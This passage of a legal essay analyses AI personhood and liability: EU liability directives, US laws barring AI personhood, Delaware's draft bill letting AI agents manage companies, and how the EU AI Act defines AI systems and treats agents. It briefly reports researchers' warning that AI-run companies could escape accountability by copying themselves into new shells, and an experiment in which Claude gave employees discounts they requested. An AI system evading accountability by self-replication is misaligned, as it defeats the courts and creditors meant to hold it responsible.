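The Commission never proposed an electronic person, and the Parliament abandoned the idea within four years. In a resolution of 20 October 2020 on civil liability for AI, the Parliament said that any legal change should begin by clarifying that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. It proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, who could not have avoided liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. It kept the 2017 ideas of compulsory insurance and a liability cap, which it set at €2 million for death or injury.

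The EU's revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software supplied over the internet, so software's lack of physical form no longer matters. When courts assess whether a product is defective, they can consider its ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer that still controls a product through updates can be liable for defects that appear later, and judges can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

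The visitor with the broken hip is better off under the directive, and nobody has to decide how autonomous the robot was. The directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data but not purely financial loss, so someone whose shopping agent buys the wrong shoes must still rely on contract law.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, failed. The Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. It borrowed its definition of an AI system from the AI Act. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Fault-based claims therefore still depend mostly on national law.

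Critics objected to giving any machine the status of an electronic person, so no legislature got as far as deciding which machines would qualify. The term was poorly defined, but that had little to do with why the proposal failed.

### American laws against AI personhood

The American states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) ruled out legal personality for AI before any court had granted it. Utah's statute forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for artificial intelligence, bodies of water, plants, weather and animals. This list suggests that legislators were at least as worried about lawsuits on behalf of rivers as they were about software.

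These laws change little for now. A shopping agent in Utah was not a person before 2024 and is not one today, so it hardly matters whether a borderline program counts as "artificial intelligence". The laws would have an effect only if a court or agency wanted to recognise such a program as a person.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. The last prohibition affects decisions that businesses might make. For instance, a court would have to decide whether an AI counts as a company's manager if the human manager approves everything it recommends.

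### Delaware's AI-run company

*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered, may take the opposite course and allow AI agents to serve as the legally recognised managers of a new type of company. The idea dates from House Joint Resolution 7 of 2025, after which the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) formed a subcommittee to design a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which participants can be exempt from some rules.

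Existing law left some doubt about whether an AI could form or run a company. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the commission that an AI probably could not form a limited liability company because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, according to Government Technology. John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, had argued in *Science* in 2023 that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI from operating a company with no human in charge. Both claims could be true, because a human could form the company and then leave the AI to run it.

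In their later joint paper, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that prohibition would fail and drive the activity offshore, whereas a legal entity gives injured parties "a defined target". Both have a stake in the proposal, since Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework, and the Secretary of State would administer the trial and chair its committee.

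The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill of 2 June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. The legal person would be the company, as with any other company, and it could own property, make contracts and be sued. An AI agent would manage it, and *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes this as giving the agent its own legal entity.

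Each AIC has exactly one owner, called its member. The bill's company provisions allow the member to be a human being or a Delaware business. But only an "entity" may join the trial, and the trial provisions define that word to exclude individuals. Every owner during the trial would therefore be another business, although it would have to name an individual as its contact.

#### The definition of "AI agent"

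The draft defines an AI agent as a software system that perceives its environment, "makes autonomous decisions", and acts to implement "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". It does not define "autonomous". The factory reordering system qualifies if the word means unattended, but if it means choosing actions that nobody specified, only the AI shopping agents and a trading program with a learned model could qualify. The shopping agent that asks before each purchase probably doesn't qualify under either meaning, because its user intervenes routinely.

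The bill defines "artificial intelligence" separately, but its definition of an AI agent does not use that term. The definition of artificial intelligence seems mainly to affect who can sit on the committee, which must include two people with experience of developing or implementing AI.

The vagueness of "AI agent" is mostly harmless at admission to the trial, because a committee approves each application, but it could cause trouble later. If an AIC has no AI agent for 30 days, a creditor can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve it. If a nervous owner began approving every important decision, a creditor might argue that the software no longer worked "without routine human supervision" and that the company had lost its manager. A court might well reject the argument, but the law should not give owners of AI-run companies a reason to supervise less.

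The Delaware draft also departs from UETA's comments and the Restatement, which treat programs as tools of the people who use them. Under the draft, the manager "is an agent of the AIC", and the word "person" includes an AI agent when it refers to the manager. The software can therefore hold a position that agency law reserves for persons, though it gains no property or rights of its own.

#### Knowledge, intent and liability

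Section 81-103 deals with the problem that divided the judges in *Quoine*, where the outcome depended on what a program's designer had known. An AI agent and its company are presumed to know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or "can derive from" its structure, abilities and training. The agent is also presumed to have intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent individual could reasonably foresee.

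If an AIC's agent bought the $2,000 laptop mispriced at $20, the shop would not need to find a human who had noticed the error. But the presumption about knowledge may go too far. A capable language model can derive far more facts from its training than it uses when making a purchase, and the draft does not say how a company could rebut the presumption.

The draft's liability rules come close to the arrangement that Bryson and her co-authors feared, but they include safeguards that the European Parliament never worked out. The company is responsible for its own debts. Its owner is not liable merely for using it as an instrument, provided the company was "adequately capitalized" when it acted. This requires, among other things, that the company's assets exceed its liabilities plus a minimum set by the Secretary of State. The owner loses protection if it used the company for fraud or a wilful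 violation of law, or let the company do business that the owner knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose.

It is unclear how much protection remains. An AIC might have assets of $400,000, no debts and a required minimum of $100,000 when its agent makes a decision for which a court orders the company to pay $2 million. The company was adequately capitalised at the time, which appears to protect the owner, but section 81-402 requires the owner to contribute whatever is necessary "to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and section 81-403 lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, these sections require the owner to add more than $1.7 million, which removes the protection. A section on dissolved companies suggests the opposite, since it limits some claims against the owner to what the owner received after the dissolution. The drafters will have to choose between these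 readings, because the choice determines whether an AIC limits liability at all.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue and be sued "at the agent's direction". But under section 81-702 of the draft, only the owner can sue in the company's name to enforce its rights.

#### Whom an AIC may deal with

The draft's most important definition may be that of "counterparty". An AIC may test its business only with a counterparty, which the draft defines as an entity that deals with the AIC. An individual does not count as an entity, so an AIC could sell office chairs to a law firm but not to a lawyer furnishing a home office.

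This would rule out the sort of business that has attracted the most attention. Quinn describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna has decided on stock and prices since April 2026 and also hires staff. As an AIC, it apparently could not serve ordinary shoppers and perhaps could not employ anyone. The drafters may have wanted to keep consumers out of the trial. If so, it is odd that an AIC must tell its counterparties where to take consumer protection complaints.

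Limiting the trial to businesses answers part of the criticism of electronic persons. Before any dealings, an AIC must disclose its owner, its liability shield and the fact that the trial is temporary, so a business that dislikes the risk can refuse or demand a guarantee. People who are injured by the company but never dealt with it don't have that choice. Applicants must describe the risks to them, but the draft does not require insurance to cover them, and they would depend on the company's capital for compensation.

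#### Objections and prospects

Quinn reports that the bill had not been introduced by 19 November 2026. It needs a three-fifths vote in each chamber because it imposes a tax and fees. The trial would end after 30 months. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor in October to request documents about the plan. Quinn also highlights the trial's secrecy, since many of the records that companies submit would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law.

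Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports a further objection from two researchers, who warn that AI-run companies could hold corporate rights and escape accountability by cloning themselves. An ordinary company can also move its business to a new shell company, but it usually has to bring staff, premises and contracts. An AI-run company might need to move only a copy of its software and some money.

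The Delaware draft addresses some of this. An AIC cannot own another AIC, and it cannot pay money out to its owner if that would leave it short of capital. But the draft does not expressly prevent an AIC from owning an ordinary Delaware company, which could then apply to own a second AIC. Nor does it expressly prevent the same software from managing both AICs. The committee could refuse the application. Its admission decisions cannot be appealed, and outsiders would see few of the records behind them.

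## "AI system": the definition in the EU AI Act

Under Delaware's draft, a committee would examine each applicant's software before it could manage a company. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, leaves that first judgment to businesses. A company that supplies or uses software in the EU has to work out for itself whether the software is an "AI system", and most of the Act applies only if it is. (General-purpose AI models, which developers can build into many different systems, have their own definition and their own chapter.)

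Misjudging whether the definition covers a system can be expensive. A company that uses a prohibited practice, such as certain kinds of social scoring, can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the limits are €15 million and 3 per cent. Much less depended on the American definition of 1999, because a contract made by a machine was probably valid with or without it.

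Suppose a bank uses a program to score loan applicants. If its staff wrote the scoring rules, with 20 points for a steady job and minus 30 for a missed payment, the program is probably not an AI system, but a model trained on past loans is one. A rejected applicant might not notice any difference. The Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, so from December 2027 the bank would have duties concerning data quality, documentation and human oversight for the trained model.

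### Drafting the definition, 2019 to 2024

The EU definition derives from one adopted in 2019 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD described an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". It added in a separate sentence that AI systems operate with varying levels of autonomy. The definition was part of a set of non-binding principles, so its vagueness did little harm.

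When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it wanted a definition that was "as technology neutral and future proof as possible" but also gave businesses legal certainty. It tried to achieve both by splitting the definition between an article and an annex. Article 3(1) covered software that produces outputs such as predictions or decisions for human-defined objectives, if its developers had used a technique listed in Annex I. The Commission could then update the annex without changing the article.

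The annex to the European Commission's proposal listed three groups of techniques: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches such as expert systems, and "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". The last group made the definition very broad. Read literally, it covered a baker's spreadsheet that predicts tomorrow's bread sales by averaging last month's, because the spreadsheet uses a statistical approach to produce a prediction for an objective that a human defined.

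Some governments thought the definition was too broad, and others thought it was too narrow. In the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), Ireland worried that the definition would cover ordinary automated processes. In the Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Italy complained that the word "software" left out AI that exists purely in hardware.

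The Council, which represents the governments, narrowed the text in stages. In November 2021 the Council of the European Union (2021) added that a system must be able to determine how to achieve its objectives by "learning, reasoning or modelling", to keep out traditional software. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the version that went to ministers a year later, deleted Annex I and with it the Commission's power to widen the definition by amending the annex. Article 3(1) now named machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and required a system to infer how to achieve its objectives. The stated aim was to distinguish AI from "more classical software systems".

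Dropping the third group had a limited effect because a recital, which explains a law but is not itself a rule, still listed logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods as examples of machine learning. The definition probably no longer covered the baker's average, but it still covered a bank's statistical credit model.

The Council of the European Union also moved autonomy from the recitals into the article. An earlier draft had required "a certain level" of autonomy without specifying the level. The Council changed this to "elements" of autonomy "for reasons of clarity and precision", although "elements" seems no more precise. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' organisations, praised the more focused definition and its reference to autonomy.

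The Parliament preferred a definition close to the OECD's. Its version of June 2023 was part of a package that passed by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The definition named no techniques, did not require a system to infer anything, and replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives". On its own, this wording would have covered the factory's reordering system, which is machine-based, runs without supervision and decides when to buy parts.

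The OECD revised its own definition in November 2023, a month before the EU's negotiators reached agreement on the Act. An AI system now had to infer from its input how to generate outputs, and its objectives could be implicit. The negotiators adopted this definition almost word for word. *Recital 12*, on the European Commission's website, lists legal certainty and international convergence among the reasons. The final article therefore matched the OECD's definition closely, as the Parliament wanted, required inference, as the Council wanted, and no longer included the list of techniques.

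| Text | What kind of thing? | Autonomy | Objectives | Must it infer? | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD (2019) | Machine-based system | "Varying levels", in a separate sentence | Human-defined | No | None named |
| Commission (2021) | Software | Only in a recital | Human-defined | No | Three groups in an annex |
| Council (2022) | System | "Elements" | A given set | Yes | Two groups in the article |
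| Parliament (2023) | Machine-based system | "Varying levels" | Explicit or implicit | No | None named |
| OECD (2023) | Machine-based system | Varies, in a separate sentence | Explicit or implicit | Yes | None named |
| Final Act (2024) | Machine-based system | "Varying levels" | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Two groups in recital 12 |

The OECD wording has spread beyond Europe. California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy for harm, uses nearly the same definition.

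### The final text, element by element

The Act required the European Commission to explain the definition in guidelines. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements. The Commission approved the draft on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and formally adopted the guidelines in July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

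Several of the elements exclude almost nothing. "Machine-based" covers every kind of computer, and according to the guidelines even biological systems "so long as they provide computational capacity". A system's objectives can be explicit, such as a cost function the developer wrote into the code, or implicit in its behaviour, so it is hard to think of software that has none. Its outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment, and virtual environments include data flows. The baker's spreadsheet could meet all of these conditions.

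**"Designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy".** Recital 12 explains autonomy as some independence from human involvement and some ability to work without human intervention. The European Commission reads this as excluding only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that needs a person to type in the data still qualifies if it then produces an output that nobody controlled manually or specified exactly. "Varying levels" sets no minimum, and the Commission's guidelines require only a "reasonable" degree of independence.

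This is closer to running unattended than to choosing actions nobody specified. The reordering system can run for months without anyone touching it, so it probably has enough autonomy, even though it only follows a preset rule. The guidelines also treat a system's capacity to infer as the source of its autonomy. If so, any system that infers is autonomous enough, and the phrase hardly ever changes whether something counts as an AI system.

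The definition says that an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Adaptiveness means that a system keeps learning while people use it, so the same input may later produce a different output. The word "may" makes this optional, so the phrase excludes nothing. A spam filter is an AI system whether it updates itself every night or never changes after its developer releases it. The European Parliament's 2017 list of characteristics for smart robots also included an optional criterion.

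The OECD text probably explains the phrases about autonomy and adaptiveness. The OECD defined an AI system in one sentence and observed in another that such systems vary in both respects. The EU's negotiators moved that description into the definition, where lawyers expect every phrase to have an effect, so the Commission had to decide what effect each one had. It treated autonomy as a requirement, which nearly everything meets, and adaptiveness as optional.

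**"Infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".** This is the element that excludes systems from the definition. The guidelines call it a "key, indispensable condition". Recital 12 contrasts systems that infer with those based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Lawyers had discussed nearly the same distinction, between automatic and autonomous systems, since the 1990s, but the drafters attached it to the verb "infers", so the word "autonomy" adds little to the definition.

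### What counts as inferring

Inference has two meanings in recital 12. In the narrower one, a system infers when it produces an output from an input, as a spam filter does when it classifies an email. This cannot be enough to make something an AI system, because a pocket calculator does the same. In the broader one, inference also includes deriving the model or algorithm from data, as when a developer trains the spam filter on emails that people have labelled. The Commission relies mainly on the broader meaning. Article 3(1) refers to how a system infers from "the input it receives", which sounds like something that happens during use, but the Commission's guidelines apply this wording to the phase in which developers build the system.

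Whether something is an AI system then depends largely on how its developers built it. Recital 12 names two groups of techniques that enable inference: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The guidelines call these "AI techniques", and they were the first two groups in the annex that the Council deleted. The list is now shorter and in a recital, but lawyers still need it to apply the definition.

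Machine learning is the easier group to recognise. The guidelines describe supervised learning from labelled examples, unsupervised learning from unlabelled data, and reinforcement learning by trial and error. Their examples range from fraud detection to language models.

Knowledge-based systems are harder to separate from ordinary programs, because people write the rules for both. Suppose two developers write software to determine whether someone qualifies for a tax credit. One writes a long series of if-then steps. The other stores 300 rules of tax law and builds an engine that combines them to answer questions nobody has worked through in advance. The first program is traditional software and the second is a knowledge-based system, but they could contain the same rules and give every taxpayer the same answer.

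The guidelines do not draw this boundary clearly. They present early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of knowledge-based AI. Later, in a passage on what distinguishes a self-driving car, they mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how to tell the two kinds apart.

### The six examples

| Example | AI system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vending machine | No | It follows rules that people wrote |
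| Factory reordering system | No | A person set the stock level that triggers an order |
| Online shop | No | Taking orders and charging cards involves no inference, though a feature that learns what to recommend would |
| Trading program | Depends | Yes if it uses a learned model, usually no if it follows fixed rules |
| AI shopping agent that asks | Yes | It runs on a trained language model and recommends a purchase |
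| AI shopping agent that does not ask | Yes | It runs on the same kind of model and decides on the purchase |

This is the first definition so far to cover both shopping agents while leaving out the vending machine, the reordering system and the basic online shop. The approval click, which made the shopping agent hard to classify under UETA, makes no difference here because Article 3(1) covers both recommendations and decisions. Under the guidelines, a suggestion is a recommendation if a person will evaluate it, and becomes a decision once the system applies it automatically.

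However, if the factory replaces its preset stock level with a neural network that forecasts demand, the reordering system becomes an AI system, even if it orders the same parts on the same days.

The definition also covers much other software besides the shopping agents. Spam filters and programs that sort holiday photographs are AI systems for the same reason the agents are. Article 3(1) does not distinguish a program that spends its user's money from one that only labels an email, because taking actions in the world is not part of the test.

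### The exclusions in the guidelines

If the definition depended only on technique, every program that learned something from data would be an AI system. The Commission tried to avoid this by describing four groups of systems that fall outside the definition, including some that can infer "in a narrow manner".

Basic data processing is the least controversial of them. It covers databases that find all customers who bought a given product, ordinary spreadsheets, and dashboards that show sales by region without recommending action. These programs do not "learn, reason or model", a test that dates from the Council's compromise text of 2021.

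Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for finding a good answer when an exact one would take too long. The guidelines' example is a chess program that searches possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a formula, without having learned from data. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked largely this way, so it may fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system. Yet the guidelines also list "search and optimisation methods" among the knowledge-based techniques that qualify. A developer of route-planning software that uses heuristics to search for short routes could therefore cite the guidelines to argue either that the software is an AI system or that it is not.

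Simple prediction systems include a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, and clearly also the baker's spreadsheet. But the guidelines define this group by performance. A system falls outside the definition of AI if a basic statistical rule could match its results, even if its developers used machine learning. Suppose a supermarket's neural network forecasts demand no better than last month's average does. Taken literally, the guidelines exclude it from the definition because of its poor performance. Schuett had found the same fault in definitions based on achieving goals. A bad forecast of bread sales does little harm, but the same reasoning would exempt a hiring tool that does no better than a crude formula.

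The most disputed exclusion concerns mathematical optimisation. It covers systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Some of the examples are reasonable, such as a weather model that uses machine learning to approximate the behaviour of clouds and so run faster, or a satellite system that uses it to predict network traffic and allocate bandwidth. The Commission reasons that the learning in these systems improves the computation and does not adjust how the system makes decisions. But the distinction is narrow. The guidelines elsewhere give software that forecasts electricity consumption from smart meters as an example of AI, and it is not obvious why that should count when predicting network traffic does not.

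The wording matters most for the bank. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that learns from past cases how much weight to give each factor, such as income or missed payments, when estimating the chance that a borrower will default. Lenders have used it for decades. One reading of the guidelines excludes the bank's model, because they say that such models "do not transcend 'basic data processing'" and treat long-established use as a sign of this. Another reading excludes only tools that make regression faster, which would leave the model inside the definition.

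The narrower exclusion seems right. The bank's model learns from data, as recital 12 requires, and the Council's 2022 text named logistic regression as machine learning. It would also be strange for the Act to list credit scoring as high-risk but exempt one of the most common ways of doing it. Still, a bank that wants to avoid the Act's duties can use the guidelines to argue that its model is excluded.

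Judged by age, some deep learning is well established too, since banks were already reading cheques with neural networks in the 1990s. And if long use suggests basic data processing, a system could fall outside the definition as it becomes familiar, whether or not it has become safer.

### Is a broad definition harmless?

In January 2025, before the Commission published its guidelines, civil-society groups including European Digital Rights asked it to make clear that comparatively simple systems can be AI systems. They feared that narrow guidelines would let a developer escape the Act by rebuilding an AI system as a set of fixed rules with the same function and the same risks.

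Businesses have the opposite worry, that the definition covers too much. The Commission can answer that the Act attaches its main duties to particular uses. Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) described the original proposal as a hybrid that paired a broad definition with defined categories and use cases. According to the Commission's guidelines, the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, so a company that wrongly classifies its spam filter as an AI system loses only a little time.

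This approach handles over-inclusion well, because a later provision can exempt a harmless system that Article 3(1) covers. The Council used the same technique in 2022, when it narrowed the high-risk category to exclude systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. But the technique does not work for under-inclusion, because rules about high-risk AI systems cannot apply to a program that is not an AI system. If the bank's lawyers successfully argue that its credit model is only basic data processing, those rules will not protect loan applicants, even though the definition is broad enough to cover spam filters.

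EU data protection law gives them some protection. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, whatever technique the software uses, so it covers the bank's handwritten points system as well as its trained model. But it does not impose the AI Act's duties to test and document a high-risk system before using it.

The answer also had an exception from the start. Article 4 required every company that supplied or used an AI system to ensure that its staff had sufficient "AI literacy", regardless of risk. The broad definition therefore burdened even a ten-person firm with a learned spam filter, which had this duty just as a hospital with a diagnostic system did.

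### The 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It changed the rules and definitions around Article 3(1) but left the article itself as it was.

Article 4 is now much weaker, since companies must take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it. One reason the legislators gave was the burden of compliance, particularly on small companies. They also rewrote the definition of "safety component", which helps to decide whether AI inside a product is high-risk, because they found the old wording unclear and thought it risked extending the high-risk category too far. Under the new definition, software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not perform a safety function. Both changes address over-inclusion where it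 had consequences, which supports the Commission's view that Article 3(1) itself can stay broad.

The European Union also postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. This delays the cases most likely to bring Article 3(1) before a court, because a bank has little reason to litigate whether its credit model is an AI system until the high-risk rules apply.

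The prohibitions could produce a case sooner. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, with conditions that protect providers who take adequate precautions. An old image editor in which the user paints every detail by hand is not an AI system, so the ban does not apply to it, although other laws may punish the person who makes the picture. This is one of the few situations where the autonomy requirement could exclude something by itself. An editor with a learned "fill in the background" tool is an AI system, so its maker would have to argue that its precautions were adequate.

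The amendments also brought back a list of techniques. The new Annex XIV assigns codes to types of AI system, so that the bodies that inspect some high-risk systems can state which types they are competent to assess. One code covers expert systems and "AI systems based on search and optimisation". The Commission can amend the list, as it could have amended the annex under its 2021 proposal. The codes apply only to software that already counts as an AI system, so they do not define the term. But they confirm that a system based on search can be an AI system, which makes the exclusion of the chess program look doubtful.

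The last code is for emerging technologies that fit no other code, "including Agentic AI", which the annex does not define. For now the missing definition does little harm, because the code affects only which inspectors may assess a system, and a shopping agent that belongs under a different code is still an AI system.

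## AI agents under a law that does not name them

The AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models but does not define AI agents. The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its AI Act Service Desk website, that the Act's two existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents", even though people use the term loosely for different things. The Commission reasons that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface, so the rules for both apply. It describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

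Few lawyers seem to dispute that the EU AI Act covers agents. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) find that agents meet every element of Article 3(1). They think the legislators deliberately left agents undefined in order to regulate systems rather than particular architectures. The law firm Steptoe also thinks the Act's existing definitions cover agents.

A company can know that the law covers an AI agent and still not know what it has to do. Suppose a start-up in Lisbon sells an agent for small offices. The start-up rents a language model from a large developer and connects it to email, a calendar, a web browser and a payment card. A furniture retailer with 60 employees uses the agent to order supplies, book travel and answer routine email, and the agent makes payments without asking. One day the office manager gives the agent 40 job applications and tells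 it to rank them.

### Who counts as the provider

The Act places most of its duties on the provider, roughly the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The start-up is therefore the provider of the agent, although it did not train the model. The large developer is the provider of the model and must document it for companies that build on it. The retailer is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. Someone who uses the same agent for private shopping is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use.

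The start-up could also become the provider of a model if it retrained the one it rents. Nannini and colleagues report that, under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, which few start-ups could afford.

Dividing the roles in this way also divides supervision. Under the July 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office supervises an agent if the same company or group makes both the agent and its model, with exceptions such as AI in regulated products. If the large developer sold its own office agent, the AI Office would normally supervise all of it. A national authority supervises the start-up's agent, while the AI Office supervises the model inside it. If the agent began making unwanted purchases after a model update, each authority would have direct power over only one of the two companies.

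The companies also know different things. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that model developers have the most technical expertise but cannot foresee every risk that arises once someone connects the model to particular tools. The start-up knows the tools, and the retailer knows what its staff ask for. A 2025 report by The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, made a similar argument. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on the report's findings, co-author Staes-Polet describes an agent as a general-purpose model with "scaffolding", such as access to outside tools. The report concludes that the Act's chapters on models and on high-risk systems can both apply to an agent, and that model developers bear a particular responsibility because they have the most resources.

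The Act gives the developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", some duties that concern agents directly. They must assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice calls for tests of how a model behaves when it has tools and pursues a goal over many steps. These duties apply whatever the start-up's customers do with the agent, but they concern large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, not mistakes such as a bad order for office chairs.

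### The purpose of an agent that can do almost anything

Whether the start-up has any high-risk duties depends largely on the agent's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, advertising, statements and technical documentation. The intended purpose of a program that reads X-rays is easy to identify, but it is harder to identify for the start-up's agent, which the company advertises as one that "handles any office task".

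Gardhouse and colleagues note that it had been unclear whether a provider could stay out of the high-risk category just by describing its product carefully. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would mostly prevent this. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising or examples suggest otherwise. On this reading, the start-up is selling a high-risk system even if every customer uses it only to buy paper.

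The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026. Their approach stops providers from advertising a product for every use and then disclaiming responsibility in the small print. But two identical agents can also differ in legal status because one company markets its agent more modestly.

Nannini and colleagues describe the resulting choice for companies that sell general-purpose agents. These companies can exclude areas such as employment and credit, both in the contract and by technical means, or they can build the agent to meet the strictest rules that its foreseeable uses would trigger. Technical exclusion is difficult because, even if the start-up made its agent refuse any request that mentions job applicants, the office manager could still ask it to sort 40 documents by years of sales experience.

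Suppose the start-up does exclude recruitment clearly and everywhere, and the manager ranks the applicants anyway. Under Article 25, anyone who modifies a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The retailer might then have to write technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements, because an employee typed one sentence. It could argue that typing a request is misuse, which the Act defines separately, and not a modification of the system's purpose. The Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25 that may settle the point.

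The retailer may also get no help from the start-up. The Act has always required the original provider to cooperate with a new one, and in 2026 the European Union amended it to state that this includes providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the amendments kept an exception for an original provider that "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that keeps the start-up out of the high-risk category therefore also frees it from helping the retailer, which would have to document a system it did not build.

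The exception is also badly worded. Read literally, it stops the whole paragraph from applying, including the sentence that ends the original provider's responsibility. The legislators evidently meant to remove only the duty to cooperate, but a national authority that wanted to pursue the start-up could cite the literal wording.

### Which uses are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose falls within one of eight areas in Annex III. The areas include education, employment, critical infrastructure and access to essential services such as credit. One such use makes the whole system high-risk.

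| Use of the office agent | Would it make the agent high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering paper and chairs | No | Annex III does not mention shopping |
| Summarising meeting notes | No | The same |
| Booking interviews at times the manager chose | Probably not | The Act exempts narrow procedural tasks |
| Ranking job applicants | Yes | Annex III covers recruitment |
| Assigning work according to employees' behaviour | Yes | Annex III covers the management of workers |
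| Checking whether a customer can afford to buy on credit | Yes | Annex III covers creditworthiness |

Requiring a person to click "approve" would not change any of these answers. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft treats human involvement as a requirement the Act places on high-risk systems, not as a reason to exempt them from that category. A company also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a task among several agents. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that if agents supply data to a system that makes decisions, the Commission would classify the combination as one system.

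Annex III is weak because it lists areas of life rather than what a program has the power to do. An agent that can spend €20,000 of the retailer's money without asking is not high-risk, but the same agent is high-risk if it ranks job applicants and leaves the decision to the manager. This is defensible for a law mainly concerned with safety and fundamental rights, since a rejected applicant has less protection than a business that bought the wrong chairs. But it means the Act barely addresses the activity that worried American lawyers in the 1990s. The Commission can add uses to Annex III only within the existing areas, so adding shopping would probably require new legislation.

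A few rules apply to the purchasing agent regardless of risk, but none requires it to buy what its user wanted. It must not manipulate people in harmful ways or exploit their vulnerabilities, and the Commission says this may require safeguards in the design. The start-up must also design the agent so that, if it writes to a salesperson at a supplier, she learns she is dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

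Gardhouse and colleagues open their paper with an example that shows this limit, perhaps unintentionally. In an experiment reported in June 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending business. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. They use the experiment to question the Act's requirements for accuracy and robustness, but those requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and running a vending machine is not a high-risk use.

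### Human oversight, logs and accuracy

If the agent's purpose includes ranking applicants, the start-up will have to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 14, the person overseeing the agent must be able to understand the agent's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The agent must also log events automatically, and the retailer must keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

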